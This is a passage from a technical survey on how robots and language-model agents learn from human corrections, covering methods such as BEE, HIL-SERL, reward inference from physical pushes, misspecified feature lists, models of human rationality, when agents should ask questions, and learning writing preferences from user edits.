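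It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. The robot practiced on T-shirts and shorts without corrections, and its successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds. None of the comparisons removes corrections from the harder tasks. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

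Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't have tried. Operators can't easily use corrections to make the robot a little faster, and correcting it gets harder as its speed approaches theirs. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops and likewise treats every correction as good.

### When corrections disagree

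Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, drop the assumption that every part of a correction is equally trustworthy. Their system leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the actions it proposes. From the takeovers, it learns what correction a person would probably make and how much such corrections vary in each direction of movement. The small policy then maximises the task reward while roughly respecting the limit

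average of (a − â)² / σ² ≤ 0.3.

For each direction, a is the policy's action, â is the predicted human correction and σ is the spread of the corrections. As a made-up example, if σ is 0.1 for the elbow joint and 0.3 for the wrist joint, moving the elbow 0.1 away from the human correction gives an average of 0.5, which breaks the limit, but moving the wrist by the same amount gives only 0.06. The policy therefore stays close to the person's corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. In one task, the spread did differ about threefold between joints.

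Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with the unadjusted model and two other ways of improving it, RLT and DSRL. RLT also trains a small policy but replaces the model's proposal with the human correction in its training data. DSRL searches for better random inputs to the model and doesn't use takeovers. Each method got 90 practice episodes per real task and 45 for the simulated one.

| Task | Unadjusted model | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
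|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% |
| Average | 39% | 42% | 57.5% | 91% |

People controlled the robot for 30.5% of BEE's training steps on average, compared with 49% of RLT's. In the charger and cloth tasks, the success rates cover only the final, precise phase. RLT reached 97% on the charger with about three times as much practice, so BEE's lead comes partly from learning faster.

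DAgger lowered the success rate on the charger task from 90% to 63%, so copying corrections can damage a policy that already works. HIL-SERL scored 0% on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Those scores are weak evidence against HIL-SERL, because it had to learn a new policy from a few dozen minute-long episodes, while BEE started from a trained model.

The spread of the corrections comes closest to describing the person's preferences in BEE, but that spread is ambiguous. People may vary their wrist angle because they don't care about it, or because the controls make it hard to repeat. The predictions are also less reliable where there are few corrections, and Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with several operators. *ReF-HIL* (2026) takes a related approach, shaping the critic's estimates around the actions that people chose.

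### Policy training or reward inference?

These methods differ in how they use a takeover and in where they get their goal:

| Method | What a takeover does | What the robot aims for |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Provides actions to copy | Acting as the person would |
| RLIF | Penalises what came before it | Avoiding takeovers |
| HIL-SERL | Provides experience to learn from | Success, as a classifier recognises it |
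| π∗0.6 | Provides actions labelled as good | Quick success, as people label it |
| BEE | Limits how far the policy can stray | A task reward |
| Reward inference from pushes | Changes the estimated reward | The estimated reward |

The main argument for training the policy directly is that many robots already have a clear goal but lack the skill to reach it. A robot that correctly inferred that a timing belt should be on its pulleys would still have to learn how to thread the belt. The mug-carrying robot, by contrast, could turn a better reward into a better path within moments because it had a planner. Direct training also doesn't need a list of features.

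Reward inference can need much less data. In Bajcsy and colleagues' study, people changed a robot's behaviour by pushing it during a single 15-second trip, whereas HIL-SERL took at least an hour of practice per task. But HIL-SERL had to learn a whole skill rather than one preference, so these figures don't show which approach is more efficient at the same job.

An inferred reward should also transfer better to new settings, such as a different table, whereas HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. Its policies can handle disturbances only within that task, such as somebody moving the motherboard during an insertion. Large models weaken the transfer argument for reward inference. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot relied on broad training data to fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours. Inferred rewards also transfer only if the earlier feedback was enough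 to determine what matters in the new setting.

RLIF, HIL-SERL and robots that plan with an inferred reward can outperform the person teaching them because they maximise a score. HG-DAgger copies the person, so it has no way to improve on their habits.

The best argument for reward inference is that the task reward can leave out some of a person's preferences. Suppose a HIL-SERL robot gets a reward of 1 when the mug reaches the table. The high path takes 40 steps and the low path takes 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the high path is worth 0.67 and the low path 0.61. Even if the person pushes the mug down on every trip, the robot will learn to prefer the high path, because its critic learns only that both paths succeed and the high one is quicker. None of the HIL-SERL experiments tests a case like this, since in all of them the person accepts the definition of success.

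RLIF could learn to keep the mug low if the person took over whenever it was too high. Its critic in effect predicts when the person will object, which partly captures what they want. But the critic doesn't separate height from speed or tilt, so nobody could check whether the robot had learned that height was the problem. Late takeovers would also distort the critic's predictions.

A designer could combine the two approaches by inferring a reward from people's corrections and then using reinforcement learning to learn the skill. Christiano and colleagues did this with comparisons instead of corrections, and Ross and colleagues suggested in their DAgger paper that a learned cost function could help a planner imitate people. For tasks with an obvious test of success, inferring a reward adds a source of error for little benefit. It makes more sense for a robot in someone's home, where two people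 may both want the mug on the table but disagree about how it should get there.

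## What happens when the agent misreads the person?

A robot that learns from a push assumes that its list of features includes whatever the person cares about and that its human model describes how the person pushes. If either assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong weights. A missing feature has to be added to the list, while a wrong human model means the robot has to reinterpret feedback it already has.

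### A push about something the robot can't represent

Suppose a robot carrying coffee tracks only how close the cup is to the table and how slowly it moves. Its path crosses a laptop, so the person pushes the arm sideways and accidentally lifts the cup a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, closeness to the table falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and speed stays the same. With the usual update and a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on closeness falls by 0.05. The robot has learned to carry the cup higher, but it will still cross the laptop. If the person pushes again, the weight may fall further.

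Updating one feature at a time doesn't prevent this, because some known feature nearly always changes a bit.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can judge whether any reward it can represent explains a person's feedback. The robot estimates the rationality parameter β from the feedback instead of fixing it in advance. If one of the rewards explains the person's push well, β is high. If none does, the person seems to be acting at random, and β is low for every reward. The researchers call this estimate *situational confidence*.

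For a push, the robot compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the known features:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u_h is the actual push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect, λ sets how much effort counts, and k is the number of joints the person can push (7 for this arm). As a made-up example, suppose λ = 1 and somebody pushes straight down with ‖u_h‖² = 4, while the smallest equivalent push has ‖u*‖² = 3.5. Then β̂ = 7. If the sideways push also has ‖u_h‖² = 4, but a push with ‖u*‖² = 0.5 would have raised the cup just as much, then β̂ = 1. Somebody who only wanted the cup higher would be unlikely to push that hard in the wrong direction.

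To decide what counts as low, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people, knowing which feature each person was correcting. The robot uses this data to estimate p, the probability that a known feature explains the push, and scales its update:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α · p · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)].

When p = 1, this is the ordinary update, in which the agent has to explain every push, even if no explanation fits well. The weight on closeness then falls by 0.05, compared with 0.005 when p = 0.1.

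Another 12 people corrected a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, scaling the update kept its path significantly closer to the right one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When it had the feature, the scaled and unscaled updates did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning with scaling but didn't feel that the robot understood them better. That makes sense, because ignoring corrections about a laptop doesn't teach the robot to take the laptop into account.

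The method can also fail to notice that the robot's list of rewards lacks what the person cares about. In a separate test, people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their own body, which wasn't on the list. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every reward. From another, some of the movements also stayed clear of a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot confidently concluded that those people cared about the laptop. The more rewards a robot can represent, the more often one of them will fit by coincidence, and the more varied the feedback it needs to notice that something is missing.

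### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for *feature traces* when its confidence, β̂, falls below a threshold. To teach it about the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

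Each point in a trace should have more of the feature than every later point, so a trace of 39 points, the average in the researchers' tests, gives 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the exponential choice rule with feature values in place of rewards. Training also pushes all traces towards the same starting value and the same final value. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it couldn't explain, which now changes the new weight.

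An expert used this method to teach a real robot arm three tasks, with one feature missing. The learned rewards were closer to the true ones than those from a neural network trained on the expert's full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulator, 12 other people taught features that weren't significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

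The researchers told participants which feature to teach, but in a kitchen the person would have to work out what the robot was missing. The researchers also note that a feature like comfort may be too abstract to trace. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to learning from demonstrations, where the person teaches each feature separately before teaching how they combine.

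### Features from a language model

Somebody who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" has named the feature the robot is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. If nothing on the list covers the complaint, the model adds a feature and writes the code to compute it. It then broadens features that are too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and removes ones that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

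The researchers tested FLEX on small grid worlds with seven combinations of faults in the list, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when a feature was too narrow. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic results, from 0.64 to 0.99.

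In a study with 12 people who typed corrections to a simulated arm, participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent. But the researchers assigned preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive, which are the ones a designer is least likely to anticipate. FLEX also ignores how much a feature matters, so "stay even further away from the laptop" wouldn't change the weight it gives to that feature.

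Language can also help with features the robot already has. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which measurements matter for an instruction. Giving the reward model the instruction as an extra input worked less well because the model easily learned coincidences in the data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they deliberately control it. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to choose which comparisons to ask for. This helps a robot that has the right feature but doesn't know its weight, but the robot can't ask about a feature that isn't among its candidates.

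### Overestimating how reliable people are

The simplest error in the human model is a wrong value of β. In the earlier mug example, suppose the person's β is 1 but the robot assumes it is 3. If the person doesn't push, the robot will be 99% sure that they don't care about height, when it should be 77% sure.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If somebody makes a choice that is d points worse than their best option, the probability of that choice under their true reward is at most

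e^(−βd).

The robot's estimate of how reliably a person picks the best option is called β. A robot that assumes β = 1 treats a two-point mistake as 14% as likely as the best choice, but one that assumes β = 5 treats it as only 0.005% as likely. Overestimating β can therefore lead the robot to nearly rule out what the person really wants after a single mistake. If β is too low, the robot learns less from each signal than it could, but it can make up for this with more signals. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

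Underestimating someone's reliability does more harm when the robot also chooses what kind of feedback to ask for. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative signal when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when they weren't. An erratic demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of options, many of which reveal little, whereas a robot can choose a comparison in which either answer is useful. Larian and colleagues' ranking of signals assumed that people never make mistakes. A robot that underestimates how reliably someone answers comparisons may therefore ask for too few of them.

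### When irrational people are more informative

β describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated these by changing one part of an ideal planner at a time, such as how far ahead it looks or how likely good outcomes seem to it.

In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. The driver had one of four preferences, so identifying the right one took 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever they preferred, which revealed almost nothing (0.006 bits). A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove worse but revealed more (1 bit), because their driving depended more on what they wanted. They also merged between those two cars if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

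The robot benefits only if it knows that the driver is short-sighted. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically irrational person as merely unreliable could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they plan well will conclude that they value the two rewards about equally.

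Knowing the type of irrationality was often enough to do better than this, even when the robot misjudged its strength. In small random environments, every type of irrationality but one was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. These results support modelling people's biases, but they don't show that real people's irrationality helps robots, because the people were simulated, each had one known bias, and the comparison used each bias at its most informative strength.

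### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No designer will have a perfect model of people, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is 0 if the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person who differs from the model by as little as they like but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person is odd, though, because they deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

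For better-behaved people, Hong and colleagues prove that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions changes with the reward. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4 on average. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

The proof assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person switch away from it. If somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make them choose vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails. They warn that a designer who relied on the limit in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

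Their experiments were reassuring. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the robot's model of the person. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually changed the robot's human model from a near-perfect pilot to this policy. As the model changed, the robot's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

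This test had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad. A designer wouldn't normally have an exact target for the human model. The limit also applies to the reward weights, and in some environments a small error in the weights causes a large error in behaviour.

Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, though they sound more optimistic. An error in the inferred reward that is proportional to the error in the model of the person can still be large if the model is poor. Chan and colleagues also scored the probability that the robot assigned to the true reward, which heavily penalises overconfidence, while Hong and colleagues measured how far the robot's best guess was from the true reward.

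### Why more data can make it worse

Suppose the robot with no laptop feature considers only whether the person wants the cup higher or lower. It expects 70% of pushes to go in the direction they want. In fact, the person cares only about the laptop, but the cup rises in 60% of their pushes. Each rise multiplies the odds of "higher" by 7/3, and each fall divides them by the same amount. After ten pushes, six of them upward, the robot is 84% sure that the person wants the cup higher. After 100 pushes, 60 of them upward, the odds are about 23 million to one in favor of "higher".

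Bayes' rule compares the agent's hypotheses only with each other, so one that fits the data slightly better keeps gaining probability even if all of them are false. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) and *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), when the model is false, the belief tends to concentrate on the best available approximation to the data. But the hypothesis that best predicts the person's pushes may be a poor description of what the person wants. More data reduces the influence of a bad starting belief but generally can't repair a bad model of how the data arose, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026).

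The robot can become overconfident even when neither hypothesis has an advantage. If the cup is equally likely to rise or fall, 100 pushes will split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. Such a split gives one hypothesis odds of at least 4,800 to one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect, in which a naive user of Bayes' rule becomes convinced that one of two equally bad models is better.

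### Testing the remedies

A designer can start by fitting β to each person and each type of signal. Ghosal and colleagues did this by asking people to pursue a known goal and measuring how well their feedback matched it. In a study with seven people, they used slippery controls to make demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β worked better than using the default value of 1 for demonstrations, and no worse for comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. The study was very small, and it assumes that people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own.

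In simulation, fitting β partly compensated for short-sightedness but didn't help with optimism. No value of β describes someone who consistently expects good luck well, because the model treats mistakes as random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one comparison to the next, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. People also change as they learn a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives guarantees for inferring such a person's reward if they follow the exponential choice rule, but notes that following the rule perfectly would require them to know exactly what each action is worth.

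Keeping several models helps if at least one of them is roughly right. In the example with 60 upward pushes out of 100, suppose the robot also considers a third hypothesis, that the person doesn't care about height and is equally likely to push up or down. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the robot ends up with a 44% belief in "higher" instead of near certainty, and nearly all the rest is on "doesn't care". Adding more values of β wouldn't have the same effect, because the robot could then attribute the pushes to a less reliable person who wants the cup higher, which is still wrong.

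Detecting surprise has the best support from tests on a real robot, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the human. A person's shaky hand could lower β̂ just as a laptop missing from the robot's features does, and a robot using feature traces would then ask the person to teach a feature that doesn't exist. Asking the person to edit the scene, as in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, could help the robot tell the two apart. If the person moves the laptop and is then satisfied, the problem was probably the laptop and not a clumsy push.

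## What does teaching an agent demand of the person?

Feature traces, lateness labels and scene edits all help a robot interpret people, but whoever provides them has to pay attention, understand what the robot needs and keep helping. Early evidence on how people do this comes from a simulated kitchen.

### How people taught a kitchen robot

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down or use objects. People couldn't tell it what to do, but they could use the mouse to send it a reward between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about, although the learning program didn't use these clicks. All but one person succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

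The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. For example, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was nothing to praise yet, so they probably meant "use this". The credit assignment methods in the earlier section can't handle such a reward, because they assign rewards only to past actions.

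People also gave more praise than punishment, as in Knox and Stone's experiments. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to teaching. In interviews, people said they had realised their feedback was working and so gave more of it. Many had also stopped clicking on objects, since it made no difference.

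### Giving people a better way to help

Thomaz and Breazeal followed this up in *Teachable Robots* (2008), which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. In one experiment, some people could guide Sophie as well as reward it. They clicked on an object, and Sophie then chose among the actions that involved it. These are the averages for 28 people without expertise in machine learning:

| | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
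|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different situations visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance roughly halved the work, probably because it let people do what they had already been trying to do with rewards.

In another experiment, Sophie showed its uncertainty by looking around. Before acting, it looked for one second at the object involved in each of its best options, so it looked around for longer when it had more options. People then timed their guidance better. The share of guidance that came when Sophie had three or more equally good options rose from 36% to 48%, and the share that came when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79% (both shares include guidance given when it had exactly three). But looking around also gave people more time to respond when Sophie was unsure, which may explain some of the improvement.

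According to MacQuarrie, people gave a more even mix of praise and blame when they could also reward Sophie itself, separately from the situation. When Sophie undid an action after a negative reward, people felt less ignored and the robot learned faster. These results fit both explanations for the preference for praise.

### When should an agent ask?

An agent should ask a question only if the answer might change what it does. Suppose keeping the mug low gains the robot 2 points if the person cares about height and nothing if they don't, but the extra time subtracts 0.5 points either way. If the robot assigns equal probability to both cases, keeping the mug low scores 0.5 points on average and keeping it high scores 0. If the robot asks first and gets a reliable answer, it scores 1.5 points half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.75. Asking therefore adds 0.25 points on average, so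 the robot should ask if interrupting the person subtracts less than that. If the robot already assigns a 90% probability to the person caring about height, asking adds only 0.05 points.

Asking first is more useful when a mistake would be serious or impossible to undo, such as spilling coffee on a laptop. If a mistake would be minor and the person is already watching, the robot can usually act and let them correct it. But Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, point out that letting people decide when to step in requires constant monitoring, which doesn't scale to several robots.

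The cost also depends on the question. UT Austin describes three types of query from work by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz, whose paper *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* appeared in 2012. With the mug, they might look like this:

| Query | What the robot asks | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Is this right?", while performing a movement | Watch and answer yes or no |
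| Demonstration | "Can you show me from here?" | Perform the task from that position |
| Feature | "Does it matter how high the mug is?" | Understand the question and know their own preference |

A feature query can spare the person many corrections, but only if the robot's features correspond to things people have words for. A label query takes the least effort, though a long series of them could easily be more annoying than one demonstration.

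What the robot should ask also depends on why it is unsure. It may never have had feedback in a situation, which a measure like HG-DAgger's "doubt" can reveal, or it may have had contradictory feedback. A designer can detect contradictory feedback by training another network to predict where the policy fails to reproduce the teacher's actions. If somebody steered left once and right once in the same situation, the policy can match at most one of those actions, and more training won't help. The robot then needs to find out which action the person prefers.

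Asking can also make silence more informative. If a robot signals that it is unsure and the person watches it carry on without objecting, that is better evidence of approval than ordinary silence. The robot has to allow for reaction time, and under one common model, 95% of reactions come within about 1.3 seconds. The person also needs a way to say that they are busy or don't know the answer.

### Asking under a limited budget

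Muraleedharan and Anamika J H's method, SPARQ, asks for help when the robot's progress stalls or reverses, as long as it has questions left in its budget and hasn't just asked one. They tested it on a simulated arm that learns to pick up a cube, with a program playing the human:

| When the robot asked | Success | Share of the budget used | Return after subtracting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
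| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled or reversed (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as a method that always asks, but so did a method that asks at random. The researchers think this is because the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than the random method and spread its questions more evenly. On average, no method used much more than a quarter of its budget, so the experiment doesn't show how well SPARQ would work with a tight budget.

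The human data in Q-OIL suggests that people already tend to step in when a robot starts to undo its progress. If so, SPARQ would ask for help at about the same times an attentive person would offer it, and would be most useful when nobody is watching the robot.

### How does an agent know it has had enough feedback?

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot estimate how badly it might still be doing. They measure this by its normalised regret,

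(V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random),

where each V is the average total reward of a policy: the best one, the robot's own and one that acts at random. If these earn 10, 9.2 and 2 points, the regret is 0.8 / 8, or 10%.

The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many possible rewards from its belief and calculates its regret under each. If the regret is below a target, say 10%, for at least 95% of these rewards, the robot tells the person that it needs no more teaching. The test it applies is slightly stricter than this, to allow for an unlucky sample. The person can also set a different goal, such as beating an existing safe policy by a certain margin.

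In small grid worlds, the estimated limit on regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and the true regret almost never exceeded that limit. Trinh and colleagues also report that in a user study, robots reached the performance people wanted without too many demonstrations, and the demonstrations didn't have to be perfect.

The method works much less well with other signals. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared it with two simpler rules in a simulated grid world. One stops when the robot is sure enough about the reward, and the other stops when its policy no longer changes. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and they fall if the robot stops too early or fails to notice that it has had enough:

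| Signal | Low regret | Certainty about the reward | Unchanged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Emergency stops | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The regret rule beat the certainty rule for every signal, since not all uncertainty about the reward affects behaviour. But a score of 0.14 for corrections means people can't yet rely on a robot learning from pushes to signal when it has received enough of them. The exact scores are hard to interpret, because Larian and colleagues averaged them over regret targets from 10% to 150%, and a robot acting at random has a regret of only 100%.

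Even with demonstrations, a robot without a laptop feature could report that it has had enough feedback while still carrying coffee over the laptop.

### Showing people what the robot has learned

A person who could see what the robot had learned might catch this mistake. But Trinh and colleagues warn that people often find it hard to tell from a policy or a learned reward whether the robot has understood them. So the robot needs to show what it has learned in a form that people can easily read. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's project summary, recommends making the agent's intentions visible, for example through gaze, because people change how they teach as their understanding of the agent changes.

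A robot arm can also show its goal by how it moves, which researchers call *legible motion*. An arm moving towards the left of two holes can swing further left than necessary, so that an observer can tell early which hole it is heading for. In their study of competent and incompetent arms, Wang and colleagues compared legible motion with ordinary efficient paths and with paths that initially headed towards the wrong goal. They expected legible motion to lead people to correct the arm earlier and to help them judge whether it would fail, but found no evidence of either.

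The study had only ten people in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. Legible motion exaggerates the arm's path to show which hole it is aiming for, but doesn't show how accurately it will get there. It therefore couldn't have helped much with half of the planned failures, in which the arm chose roughly the right place but missed the hole.

Legible motion may even have had a drawback. People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to be slightly more precise, which supports the common assumption that people trade effort against precision. Effort and precision were less strongly linked when the incompetent arm used legible motion than when it took efficient paths.

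### Do people watch a good robot less closely?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may step in late because they have come to trust the robot. As an earlier section described, Wang and colleagues found the opposite. People also stepped in sooner with the competent arm:

| | Competent arm | Incompetent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a correction (efficient paths) | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Planned path still to go at that point (efficient paths) | 14% | 5% |
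| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

This doesn't rule out Zhu and colleagues' explanation. The participants supervised 64 attempts in one session and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded, so they had a good reason to stay alert. Somebody whose robot has worked well for months might expect a lot from it and still stop watching. The robot's competence also stayed the same, so the study can't show how people react as a robot improves.

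Wang and colleagues advise more caution about treating a person's silence as approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of uncorrected attempts with the competent arm were planned failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent arm. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the table. In each session, the competent arm planned to fail in about 16 of its 64 attempts, and people missed 2.8% of those failures, or about 0.4. They left about 44 attempts uncorrected, so around 1% of the uncorrected attempts were planned failures. For the incompetent arm, the same calculation gives about 5 failures in 21 uncorrected attempts, or 26%. This supports the earlier point that silence is least reliable when a robot often fails.

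### Whose correction counts?

Suppose two people share a kitchen, and one likes the mug low while the other likes it high. A robot that assumes it has a single user will treat their disagreement as one person's mistakes. If it expects 70% of pushes to go in the direction the person wants, as in the previous section's example, then after ten pushes down and two up, it will calculate odds of nearly 900 to one that "the person" wants the mug low. It will ignore the second person's preference because they push less often. That person may care less about height, but they may also be less confident around robots or less often at home.

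The robot could keep a separate estimate of what each person wants, if it can tell who is pushing. This solves the problem when it serves one person at a time. When both are at the table, more data about what each wants won't determine whose preference should win. Averaging their preferences could produce a height that neither likes. The household has to choose a rule, such as letting the person who asked for the coffee decide. Safety probably needs a different rule that lets anyone stop the arm, whoever it is serving.

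People can also differ in how they teach, as the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' study did. An agent that combined their feedback without modelling this difference would mistake it for a difference in what they want.

### How far do these studies generalise?

Most participants in these experiments were not typical of the people who might one day own a robot. The 18 people in the first Sophie study gave their experience with machine learning a mean rating of 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average. Wang and colleagues recruited people from their university community, with an average age of about 28. The participants in the first study of pushes and in Q-OIL were also technically experienced.

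Wang and colleagues analysed about 1,950 corrections from 60 people, and their tests of timing treated each correction as independent. They acknowledge that one person's corrections may resemble each other, which would make the timing results look more certain than they are. This is less of a problem for their results on missed and unnecessary corrections, which compare people instead of individual corrections.

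The preference for praise is among the better-supported findings, since it appeared in several tasks and with different groups of people. The evidence that competence affects corrections comes from one study, in which an experimenter waited behind a curtain within reach of an emergency stop button. People alone with a robot at home might correct it earlier or be more reluctant to touch it.

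## Do corrections and user reactions teach language-model agents what users want?

Most people who correct a language model are trying to finish a task, not teach the model. For example, someone who dislikes a drafted email might rewrite the opening because they have to send it. Developers can therefore collect many corrections without recruiting teachers, but the people making them have no reason to explain what they want.

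### What an edit shows

Suppose a model drafts "Dear Ms Okafor, I am writing to inform you that the meeting has moved" and the user changes it to "Hi Ada, the meeting has moved". The edit provides a version the user rejected, a version they preferred, and a rough measure of the work the draft caused them. Researchers usually measure this work by *edit distance*, the smallest number of words or word fragments the user would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Here the edit distance is 10 words, with two replaced and eight deleted.

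The edit doesn't show why the user made it. The user may dislike formal openings, or Ada may be a friend. Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of effort, since finding one wrong figure can take longer than deleting a paragraph. A draft that the user leaves alone has an edit distance of zero, even if they left it alone only because they were in a hurry.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which the agent guesses the preference behind a user's edit and writes it down, for instance as "informal, short, no closing". The agent adds this description to its instructions for later drafts and tries to keep the total edit distance low. The model doesn't change, since retraining it for each user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. The user can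 also read the description and correct it.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, looks up the most similar past tasks and asks a language model to merge the preferences it inferred from them. The agent then uses the merged preference to write its draft. If the user changes a lot, CIPHER asks the language model to explain the edit and stores the answer. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it just used, because the language model, if asked to explain the edit, would wrongly answer that the user has no preference.

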